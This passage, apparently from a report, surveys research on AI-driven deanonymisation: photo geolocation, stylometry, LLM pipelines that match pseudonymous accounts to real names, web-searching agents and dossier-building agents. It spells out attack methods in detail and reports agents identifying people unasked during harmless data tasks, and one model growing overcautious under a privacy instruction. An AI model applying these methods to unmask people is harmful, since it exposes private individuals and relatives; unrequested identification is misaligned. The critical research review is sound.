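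An advertiser might not mind that last kind of mistake. It also shows how much a phone contains about people who never agreed to share their data. About 24% of the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", nearly 10% a relative or a relationship, and 2% a child. One inference correctly stated that the participant, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition. After the experience, 52% of participants said it would change which permissions they gave to apps. Participants could refuse to share their own data in future, but their friends and relatives had no say in what the participants' phones revealed about them.

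### Places from photographs

A photo may show where someone took it even after they remove its location data. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six regions of the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. In their system, a model first lists the visible clues, such as plants, buildings and road markings. The system then narrows the location from a broad region to a point on the map.

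| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 58% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 48% | $0.12 |

Broad features such as climate and terrain were mostly enough to identify the region, but the models usually needed something small and distinctive to get within a kilometre. A photographer deciding what to crop may never have noticed the detail that reveals the street.

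Both models were small and cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But 479 of the 525 photos came from existing research collections, and the models may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate the results. Accuracy also depends on where the photo was taken. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a paper on a specialised location model, warns of larger errors in regions that are scarce in the training data. Only 39 of the 525 test photos were from Africa. Even a correct location may be a holiday beach or a friend's garden, so an attacker looking for a home address would need several photos or some other clue.

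### Authors from writing style

Stylometry can point to a person even when the text contains no personal facts. Writers make many small choices without thinking, such as whether to write "while" or "whilst" and how often to use a semicolon. Traditional programs count hundreds of these features in writing samples from each candidate, then pick the candidate whose habits are closest to those in the unattributed text.

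Language models can also measure writing style. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen writing by the author it was trained on better than writing by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book.

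Eight authors is a very small pool of candidates. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan, of the Netflix study, and several colleagues tried traditional stylometry on 100,000 blogs. Their program named the right author about 20% of the time, while a random guess would almost never be right. When they let the program decline to answer, about 80% of the names it gave were right, but it correctly identified only half as many authors. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, also describe the accuracy of standard methods as "uncomfortably high" even with many candidates.

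General-purpose language models can make such comparisons without special training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a test on film reviews and blogs in which models picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for possible authors itself, collects samples of their writing, and has a model compare them with the unknown text using measured features of style.

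Newer models can sometimes name an author without being given candidates or writing samples to compare. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, and it named her. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The reasons it gave were often nonsense, and Piper suspects that the model made them up afterwards. In *claude knows who you are*, a blogger who claims to have almost no public profile reports the same experience. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a model identifying a journalist from a passage in their 2019 book, but the book could have been in the model's training data.

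These were anecdotes from people who write a lot online. In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the ability on a much larger scale in *Frontier models need only one text*. Their best test data were 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers, but its records showed who wrote each review. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and did this part of the work alone, so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. From a single review, with no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right 49% of the time, and the weakest of the five models 5%.

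Content was probably a clue as well as style. A review shows what its writer knows and cares about, and few people are experts on any one narrow topic.

The researchers also tested texts published after Opus 5.5 came out. Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of new papers on language processing and the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. Its success on Reddit ranged from 79% on a forum for C++ programmers to 13% on one about anthropology. Across the public texts, it reported confidence of 25% or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker could get good precision by ignoring the rest.

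The main protection was having written little that a model could learn from. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of stories by people it rated as well known to it, and for none of the 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. Similarly, Piper found that Claude failed to name friends who publish almost nothing under their own names, but it sometimes named other members of their circle, which could still help someone looking for them.

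On Reddit, the correct answer was a username. A model that attributed an unsigned complaint about night shifts to the user saltmarsh_owl would have linked it to four years of her posts, but that link would not have revealed her real name, Ines Falk.

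## Experiments that match accounts across databases

An attacker who has found saltmarsh_owl's posts still needs a source that names Ines Falk, such as a staff directory or an online CV, to match them against. Narayanan and Shmatikov solved this matching problem for film ratings, but much of the evidence is now ordinary writing. In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues published three experiments on this problem. All three used closed databases, which means the researchers fixed the candidate pool in advance and knew the right answers. They tested a web-searching agent separately.

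### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The system works in four stages. In the extract stage, a language model condenses an account's posts into a short profile. It discards most posts because they are jokes, one-line replies or remarks that anyone could have made. Four years of posts by saltmarsh_owl might be reduced to "children's nurse, works nights, three-legged greyhound, twin brother who bakes".

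The search stage compares this profile with every candidate's profile. To do this quickly, the system converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program can then treat each list as an arrow and compare two arrows by the angle between them. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the embedding of the nurse's profile were (3, 4), a candidate at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96, and a candidate at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number represents a specific trait such as owning a dog.

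The Netflix formula would treat "paediatric nurse" and "looks after sick kids at night" as different entries, but their embeddings would be close together. Closeness is only a rough guide, though, because another night nurse with a greyhound might score higher than the right person.

In the reason stage, a language model reads the nearest profiles and picks the likeliest match. It can weigh details against each other, for example when one candidate fits in every way except that she is afraid of dogs. Reading profiles takes far more computation than comparing numbers, so the search stage has to shorten the list first.

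The calibrate stage ranks the resulting guesses by confidence, and the attacker keeps only those above a cutoff. Lermen and colleagues chose cutoffs that gave 90%, 98% and 99% precision.

### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers and people in technology companies. Many users write under pseudonyms, but some link to their LinkedIn profile, an online CV under their real name. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 of these LinkedIn profiles. A language model then removed names, web addresses, usernames and other direct identifiers from the matching Hacker News accounts. For each LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the owner's account among about 89,000 active users, much as an employer might look for a job applicant's pseudonymous account.

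The search stage returned the 100 nearest accounts. One model selected the best match or none, and a stronger model then checked the selected pair and gave a confidence score. The researchers ran this check twice, once with brief reasoning and once with extended reasoning.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
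| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and brief reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and long reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Long reasoning clearly helped only at 99% precision. At 90%, the brief check did just as well, so an attacker who can accept one wrong name in ten would have no reason to pay for longer reasoning.

The Netflix-style method used 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers, cities and schools, instead of films. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people. But it could not reliably distinguish these correct matches from wrong ones, so almost no matches remained when the researchers required high precision.

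That near-zero figure makes the older method look worse than it is. It had to work with facts that a language model had extracted from free-form posts, which would leave most of the 332 entries blank. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of attacker the Netflix data. When the attacker knew very little about the target, LLM agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical matching method identified 56.0%. Language models' much larger advantage on Hacker News comes mainly from their ability to use writing, which the older method can't use directly.

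The 45.1% recall at 99% precision is also less certain than it seems. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones. If a single wrong match had received a slightly higher confidence score, the researchers might have had to raise the cutoff and lose many correct matches. In a separate test of pool size, they report only 33.0% recall at the same precision and with the same 89,000 candidates. Recall at 90% precision is based on many more errors and differs less between the two tests, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

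### Film discussions on Reddit

The second experiment is closer to the Netflix attack because it uses only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues selected people who had posted in 2024 on r/movies, Reddit's largest general film forum, and on at least one of five smaller film forums, such as one for horror films. They treated each person's r/movies posts as one account and their posts on the smaller forums as another. They kept only the 9,781 people who had mentioned at least one film in each account, since no method based on taste in films could match the others.

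A language model turned the posts into reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating. It usually had to estimate the rating from the writer's tone. Both the new system and the Netflix-style method used these reviews as input.

Lermen and colleagues use an invented film to show how reading comments can help match accounts. Someone rates the film 7 out of 10 and praises one actor in a rooftop fight. Among the candidate accounts, one gives it 8 and likes the visuals, another gives it 6 and praises the same actor in the same scene, and a third gives it 3. The first two ratings are equally close to 7, so a formula that compares only ratings can't choose between them, but a language model that also reads the comments picks the account that mentions the rooftop fight.

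Most people had mentioned few of the same films on both sides. The average was 2.5 shared films, and nearly half of the people had only one.

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| **All** | **9,781** | **8.5%** | **2.8%** |

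The researchers' headline result, up to 68% recall at 90% precision, is therefore a best case. Recall for film fans as a whole was 8.5%, and the heavy posters, whom the system found about half the time, were only 2.5% of the people tested. The system found just 3.1% of the people with one film in common, but that group was so large that this comes to about 147 people, compared with about 116 heavy posters. Someone who writes little is much safer than someone who writes a lot, but an attacker who searches everyone will still identify some people who write little.

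### Reddit histories split in time

In the third experiment, the researchers split individual Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later half. They chose people active for at least three years, discarded a year of comments around the split, and required at least 100 comments on each side. The gap prevented the system from matching people through a news story or a house move they had discussed in both halves. The task resembles finding someone who has abandoned one account and returned under another name.

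The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves against a pool of 10,000 later ones. The search stage ranked the right half first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. A language model then chose from those 15, so recall could not exceed about 80%.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
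| Search only | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and selection | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, selection and sorting | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The last row adds a better way of ranking the guesses, which nearly doubles recall at 99% precision. The system makes the same correct guesses as before, but the new ranking separates them better from the wrong ones.

Similarity scores are a poor guide to which matches are correct, because they measure how alike two profiles are, and two strangers can be very alike. Suppose the system proposes two matches. One joins two profiles of a Californian software developer who hikes and has a dog. The other joins two profiles of a children's nurse with a three-legged greyhound, though one mentions a mandolin and the other a dislike of coriander. The first pair might score 0.95 and the second 0.85. But the second match is more likely to be correct, because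 thousands of people fit the developer's description and very few fit the nurse's.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether similarity scores could separate people who had a match in the pool from people who had none. They took 5,000 of each and ranked them together by each person's highest score. People with a match would have ranked first if the scores worked well, but the order was barely better than random.

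To solve this, the researchers showed a small language model two proposed matches at a time and asked which was more plausible. The model can easily rank a match based on a three-legged greyhound above one based on a liking for hikes, without having to score either. The comparisons follow the rules of a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players with similar results meet in each round. After every round, the program updates each match's rating with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a match of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A match twice as strong as its rival should therefore win two times out of three, and beating a strong rival raises a match's rating more than beating a weak one.

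Comparing each of 5,000 matches with every other would take about 12.5 million comparisons. The tournament used 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each, or about 37,500 in all.

Sorting is useless to someone who wants to identify one person, because a single match has no others to be ranked against. It also isn't always better than asking a model for a confidence score. On the film discussions, sorting cut recall at 90% precision by more than half compared with the confidence scores the researchers already had. Those scores came from a much stronger model that had read each pair carefully, while a small model did the sorting. The tournament is therefore a good replacement for similarity scores, but not for a capable model's own judgment.

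### Larger candidate pools

Ten thousand or even 89,000 candidates is a small pool compared with the number of people on Reddit. To estimate what would happen in a larger one, Lermen and colleagues ran the LinkedIn experiment with pools of different sizes and drew a straight line through the results. The measured figures and the extrapolated ones look like this, all at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search only | Basis |
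|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | extrapolated |
| 10 million | 36.2% | 0% | extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | extrapolated |

The line for search and reasoning is recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*), where *N* is the number of candidates and recall is in percent. Each tenfold increase in *N* lowers recall by about nine percentage points. For the Reddit histories, extrapolating a similar line gives about 35% recall with a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues call that extrapolation coarse and say it needs large margins of error.

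A straight line may also be the wrong way to predict identification rates in larger pools. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) studied 476 curves showing how identification gets harder as pools grow. Several common ways of extending such curves, including a straight line on a logarithmic scale, produced both large overestimates and large underestimates. In one example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A straight line would predict 61% in a pool of 10,000, while the paper's model predicts 21%.

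How quickly a method loses accuracy as the pool of people grows depends on how their traits are distributed. By one estimate, an older program that identified authors from their writing would lose accuracy fast once the pool passed 100 to 1,000 people. A face recognition system that did about equally well with 100 people would still pick the right face out of everyone on Earth 62% of the time.

Lermen and colleagues' measurements look more like the second kind so far, since recall fell gradually between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates, with no sign of a sudden drop. Rocher and colleagues also measured a slightly different quantity, the success rate when a program must always name someone, so their curves can't simply replace the straight line. The figure for a million candidates seems a reasonable guess, but there is little reason to rely on the figure for 100 million, a pool more than a thousand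 times the size of the largest tested here.

### When most people have no match

In every result so far, the pool of candidates included the person the system was looking for. But most job applicants have no pseudonymous Hacker News account.

The LinkedIn result, rounded, was 45% recall at 99% precision. If an attacker searches for 1,000 people who all have an account in the pool, the system makes about 450 correct matches and 4.5 wrong ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 have an account, it makes 4.5 correct matches. Assuming it still makes 4.5 wrong ones, precision falls from 99% to 50%, even though the system has not changed.

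The general formula is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*m* + (1 − π)*u*)

where π is the share of people who have a match, *r* is recall, *m* is the share of people with a match for whom the system names the wrong account, and *u* is the share of people without a match for whom it names any account at all. The example used 0.45 for *r* and 0.0045 for both *m* and *u*.

Setting *u* equal to *m* probably overstated the system's accuracy. When the right account is in the pool, the system often picks it over the wrong ones. When it is missing, any account the system picks is wrong. If *u* were three times as high as in the example, only about a quarter of the names would be right. The LinkedIn experiment can't show whether *u* is higher than *m*, because everyone in it had a match.

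Lermen and colleagues tested this with the Reddit histories. They added the earlier halves of 5,000 histories whose later halves were not in the pool, counted how often the system named someone anyway, and put the rates into the formula. They left out the tournament because its ratings depend on which matches compete. They report that recall at 90% precision never fell below about 9%, even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the attack still works when very few people have a match.

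An attacker who expects few matches can do better than the simple example suggests by setting a stricter cutoff. Finding 9% of the people who have a match, with few mistakes, may be more useful than finding 45% along with many false matches. The principle is sound, but 5,000 people without a match are far too few to support the figure for 1 in 10,000.

If the attacker searches for ten million people, of whom 1,000 have a match, a system with 9% recall finds 90 of them. Precision of 90% then allows only ten wrong names among nearly ten million people, or about one in a million. If even one wrong name had passed the strict cutoff in the test of 5,000, the estimated precision would have been about 4%. The published result therefore implies that none passed, and the formula treated the true rate of wrong matches as zero.

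Finding zero false matches in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, precision would be under 2% if 1 person in 10,000 had a match, but still above 55% if 1 in 100 did. Even these limits are a little optimistic, because the researchers had to choose the cutoff using the same data. The test is fair evidence that an attacker who accepts only the strongest matches can maintain reasonable precision when 1 person in 100 has a match. It provides almost no evidence about the 1 in 10,000 case, which may be closer to searching a whole platform for the author of one post.

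### People who were not hiding

The researchers could check the LinkedIn matches only because the users had published the link themselves, which means those users weren't trying to hide. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* notes that none of the people in the experiments had been trying to limit what others could learn about them. A reader raised the same objection under the researchers' online summary and suggested that people who want to stay anonymous would share fewer identifying details.

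Removing direct identifiers afterwards only partly solves this problem. The language model deleted usernames, personal websites and the names of people's own software projects. It kept universities, colleagues' names, local cafés, hobbies and technical skills, because searching for any one of these would not lead straight to the person. Someone trying to stay anonymous from the start might never have mentioned a local café and would surely have hesitated to name colleagues.

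Experiments that split one Reddit account in two have a different weakness, which is that the person had no reason to behave differently in the second half. The profiles could include the forums a person visited, so a nurse who posted about greyhounds and a rare illness before the split would probably do so after it. If she had opened a new account to get away from the old one, she might have avoided both forums. The film experiment is somewhat more realistic because it compares what people say in different places, but they were still posting openly from one account.

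Some features of the experiments make the task harder than it would be in practice. Two accounts that someone uses at the same time can both mention the same tram strike, but the one-year gap removed such clues. The system also relied mostly on what people said and little on how they wrote. An attacker could add stylometry, photographs or posting times.

Another possible problem is that a model may have seen a Hacker News bio with its LinkedIn link during training and remembered whose account it was. Lermen and colleagues think memorisation can't explain all the results, partly because longer reasoning improved them. In the LinkedIn experiment, however, it did so only at the strictest cutoffs. More convincingly, they suspect that LinkedIn profiles, unlike Hacker News posts, are missing from most training data. And in the film experiment, the model had to connect two halves of an account that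 nobody had published as separate people, so there was no link to remember.

The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for people who are really hiding. But they defend their precision, arguing that their attacks keep false positives rare, so when the system names someone, the name is probably right whatever the setting. By this reasoning, a careful person's vague profile would make the system return no name more often without making it more error-prone.

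The formula shows that even if the false-positive rates carry over perfectly, precision doesn't, because it also depends on how many people have a match. The evidence on whether the rates themselves carry over is mixed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) come close to testing this directly. They created 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people, so they knew whom each interview described, and asked language models to identify the person and give a confidence level. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

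Wen and Li then took web search away from some models, which left them with much less evidence. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash behaved as Lermen and colleagues would hope. They were confident far less often, and over 93% of their confident answers were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's confidence ratings became much less reliable, with the share of "Very High" answers that were correct falling from 99% to 55%. Wen and Li also found that a confidence cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its confidence was "Very High" but only 44% of the time when it was "High".

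Face recognition has the same problem with fixed cutoffs. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the best similarity cutoff depends on the software and the people it searches for, so operators have to recalculate it for each use. Someone trying to identify pseudonymous accounts has no known answers with which to set the cutoff. The argument about false positives is therefore plausible for some models, but an attacker couldn't tell whether it applied to their own.

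Luc Rocher, who worked on the scaling law, made a broader criticism in a Verge article, Hart (2026), *AI tools can unmask anonymous accounts*. Rocher said that carefully prepared datasets don't correspond neatly to the real world and worried that readers would conclude privacy was dead. Hart notes that Lermen and colleagues reported avoiding real pseudonymous users for ethical reasons. They would not say whether they had tried the system outside the study.

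Lermen and colleagues have also kept their code and processed data private, because releasing either could help someone attack real accounts. This is defensible, but it prevents other researchers from rerunning the experiments. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, doesn't add a replication. Its abstract describes the LinkedIn and film experiments but leaves out the one with histories split in time and no longer gives the figure of 68%. Lermen and colleagues keep their conclusion about practical obscurity.

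The closest to independent support comes from a similar system in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026). It also shortens the list with an embedding search before a language model reads the texts. The model then compares small groups of texts and picks the one in each group most likely to share an author with the text in question. The winners go on to the next round, and the final ranking is decided by voting across several runs. On anonymous reviews, the system found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands with accuracy "well above chance". Chance in a pool of that size is less than one in ten thousand, so even low accuracy could be well above it. The result confirms that the approach works on other data, but not that it works as well as Lermen and colleagues report.

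## Experiments with agents that investigate people on the open web

In the matching experiments, the researchers supplied the list of candidates. Someone who wants to know who writes as saltmarsh_owl has only her posts and a search engine, so they have to find candidates before choosing between them. LLM agents can do both. They can also start from a name, such as Ines Falk, and collect whatever they can find about her on the web.

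Tests on the open web are closer to a real attack but harder to interpret. Lermen and colleagues could not trade recall for precision by moving a cutoff, as they did with closed databases, because their agent gives a single answer for each person. They also could not tell how much of the work the agent did and how much the search engine did. Most of the tests are small because researchers need people whose identity they can verify.

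### From a stripped profile to a name

For the largest of these tests, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model wrote a description of each user from what their posts stated and implied. As in the LinkedIn matching experiment, it then removed direct identifiers. It also made some details vaguer. For example, if someone had founded a well-known programming community, the description would no longer name it. The agent received only this description and had to find the person on the web.

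It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, with a margin of error from 86% to 93%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues repeated the test with two small groups of Reddit users: academics whose usernames revealed their real names, and people who had posted their LinkedIn addresses on a software careers forum to get comments on their CVs.

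| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

(The published counts for Hacker News leave one user unaccounted for.)

The career forum was probably harder because many people there discussed software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that would set them apart. The agent gave only ten names for this group, nine of them correct, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

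Everyone in these three groups had made their identity public, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The counts allow a rough check of their argument that misidentifications would stay rare among people who are more careful to hide their identity.

When the agent failed to find the right Hacker News user, it named someone else 22% of the time. Suppose it investigated 100 careful people and could find only ten. If it gave a wrong name for 22% of the other 90, it would produce about 20 wrong names and ten right ones, a precision of only 33%. The agent did better on the career forum, where it failed to find 27 people but gave only one wrong name. At that rate, its precision among the careful people would be about 75%. It did worse with the academics than on Hacker News, giving a wrong name for five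 of the 12 people it failed to find. The two Reddit groups are too small to be conclusive, but they give little reason to assume that 90% precision would hold for people who are hiding.

### Redacted interviews, searches and chats

Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on people who had not revealed their identities themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released transcripts of an AI system's interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had removed details such as names and publication titles, but the scientists' descriptions of their methods and projects remained.

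The researcher Tianshi Li soon showed that LLM agents could match some of these descriptions to published papers. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li tried 24 of the scientists and identified six. Lermen's team then tried 33 who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names to be right. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but most of the difference comes from trying more people, since the success rates were 27% and 25%. In a separate attempt on the same transcripts, Ko and colleagues also confirmed six scientists. They can't tell whether these are the same six, because neither they nor Li disclosed the names.

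Ko and colleagues report that their agent used a description of someone's methods to identify a narrow research area, looked for papers in that area, and then ruled out people whose role or timing did not fit. In one case, it found nearly the same statement of research philosophy in a transcript and on a scholar's public profile.

Even after an agent finds the right paper, it may have to work out which author is the person it is investigating. Suppose a scientist describes an unusual way of tracking eels and only one paper matches, but that paper has six authors. The agent then has to use other clues, such as the scientist's remarks about supervising a student or doing the fieldwork.

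Some doubt remains about the matches because Lermen and colleagues had no list of correct answers. Instead, they compared each transcript with the public profile of the person the agent had named. But the agent had already chosen that person because the profile seemed to fit the transcript, and a co-author with a similar role might fit just as well. They rejected two names because the transcript contradicted the profile, so checking by hand can catch mistakes, but only when the transcript contains a contradiction. Lermen and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their results or Li's.

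Ko and colleagues got similar results with much older records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released a large set of its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. Their agent searched the web for people who matched, and they corroborated ten of the names it proposed. One history contained repeated searches about a specialised profession, some local institutions and certain kinds of venue. Only one person matched this combination, although each clue alone matched many people.

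Identifying the person behind a search history also links them to every other search in it, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis. The researchers picked histories that looked promising, so the ten names don't show how many AOL users an agent could identify.

The best-verified match in this part of the study came from ChatGPT conversations. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters from a collection of 1,916, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the name because that person belonged to their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. No single message identified the person, so the agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and several events that matched a public career history.

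One match from 30 conversations is a low rate, although the agent could narrow many of the others to a broad group. Ko and colleagues argue that chats can reveal more than searches because an assistant asks follow-up questions. Someone who searches for "knee pain" reveals little, but if an assistant asks how the injury happened, they may mention the race, the town and the weekend.

### Agents that link records in tables

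Some agents can identify people without searching the web. Many companies now give their staff AI assistants that can open files and run code, and Ko and colleagues tested whether such agents could match records across two datasets.

The researchers first tested the agents on the Netflix data. The agents received the records of 1,000 subscribers and two to eight ratings by one of them, and had to find that person's record. To imitate an attacker's imperfect knowledge, the researchers changed about half of the known ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agents had only general instructions in plain language, while the classical method used weights and cutoffs that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed for this task.

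| Ratings known | Classical method, 14-day tolerance | Classical method, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 had a large lead only when the attacker knew just two ratings. Ko and colleagues emphasise its score of 79.2%, against 56.0% for a classical method, but this slightly exaggerates the gap. The classical method allowed dates to differ by no more than 14 days, although the researchers had moved some of them by up to 21. Allowing 21 days raised its score to 60.2%. Claude 4.5 did worse than both versions of the classical method because it often failed to pick one of several plausible records.

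The agents needed little expert guidance, which matters more here than their accuracy. In 2008 the attack required two computer scientists who could devise a scoring formula, but GPT-5 did at least as well when given a general description of the task.

Ko and colleagues then created InferLink, a set of artificial cases for studying when agents link people. Each case has two tables of ten people, with exactly one person in both. The tables share five columns. Three contain broad facts, such as the kinds of product someone buys, and two contain rarer ones, such as an unusual number of refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own. The shared facts concern personal habits in 20 cases, times and places in another 20, and a mix of the two in the remaining 20.

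The researchers used every pair of tables with three different requests:

- The user asks a harmless question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.
- The user asks the agent to find any customer who appears in both tables.
- The user gives a particular customer's number and asks for that customer's anonymous record.

This table gives the share of cases in which each agent identified the right person:

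| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The agents mostly complied when the user asked them to identify someone. The result in the first row is more surprising, because nobody had asked for an identity. At work, this could expose people without anyone intending it. For example, Ines Falk's ward manager might give an assistant the staff rota and the replies to an anonymous survey, and ask whether night shifts lower morale. The assistant might answer and add that the angriest reply seems to be from Ines.

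However, the harmless questions gave the agents a reason to identify people. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that required both tables, and the obvious way to relate reviews to spending is to work out which reviewer is which customer. A human analyst might do the same, but the agents could apparently finish most of these tasks without identifying anyone. GPT-5 completed 87% of them while identifying the shared person in only 13%. The measure of completion ignored the quality of the answer, so GPT-5's answers may have been less useful than Claude's.

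Real tables would also be harder to match because they contain thousands of people, many of them similar, and aren't designed to make one person stand out. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may either link people better or refuse more often.

In the test, adding a general instruction to protect privacy reduced identifications to 7% or less of the harmless cases and lowered the completion rate for those tasks by five to ten percentage points. Claude became too cautious when the user named a customer, and its completion rate for those requests fell from 99% to 45%. Such an instruction could protect the nurses in the survey from a well-meaning manager, but not from an attacker who runs their own agent and leaves the instruction out.

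### Dossiers on volunteers

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026) reports the largest test of what an agent can find out about a named person. The agent writes a dossier, a report of what it can find or infer about one person. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the deanonymization experiments published in February, so the study is not an independent check on those results. But it addresses a different question and has better ground truth, because the people in the dossiers could say whether the contents were true.

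The agent starts with a name and enough information to tell the person apart from others with the same name. It then searches social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. It forms guesses about the person, tests them against other sources and writes up the results with almost no human help. It has no access to closed government or company systems, but it can use services that search data from past leaks. Anyone can pay for those services, though the people whose data leaked never chose to make it public.

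About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Antipov reports that 89 volunteers read their full dossier and answered questions about it, rating its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median participant counted 11 surprising findings. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

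Some of the most private findings came from combining facts that were harmless on their own. In one dossier, the agent estimated that the participant's current relationship might have begun in 2017, and dated an earlier relationship from 2017 to 2019. The overlap suggested an affair, which the participant confirmed. In another case, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. The participant did not think the address was recorded anywhere online.

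The agent also used technical traces that few people think about. Programmers often store their work in a system called Git, which records the time and the computer's time zone with each saved change. If the time zone on someone's changes is different for two weeks in August, that person probably travelled. According to Paleka and colleagues, the agent also guessed web addresses to look for parts of websites that no page linked to.

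Other findings were about participants' relatives. The agent connected one participant to their father, a colonel, although the participant said neither of them had ever mentioned the relationship publicly. Another dossier described how a participant's father had disappeared from the family home, which most of the participant's friends did not know. Antipov mentions a third case, about a relative in a psychiatric institution.

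In some cases the agent also started from a volunteer's known identity and found their pseudonymous accounts on the open web. These are individual cases and don't give a success rate.

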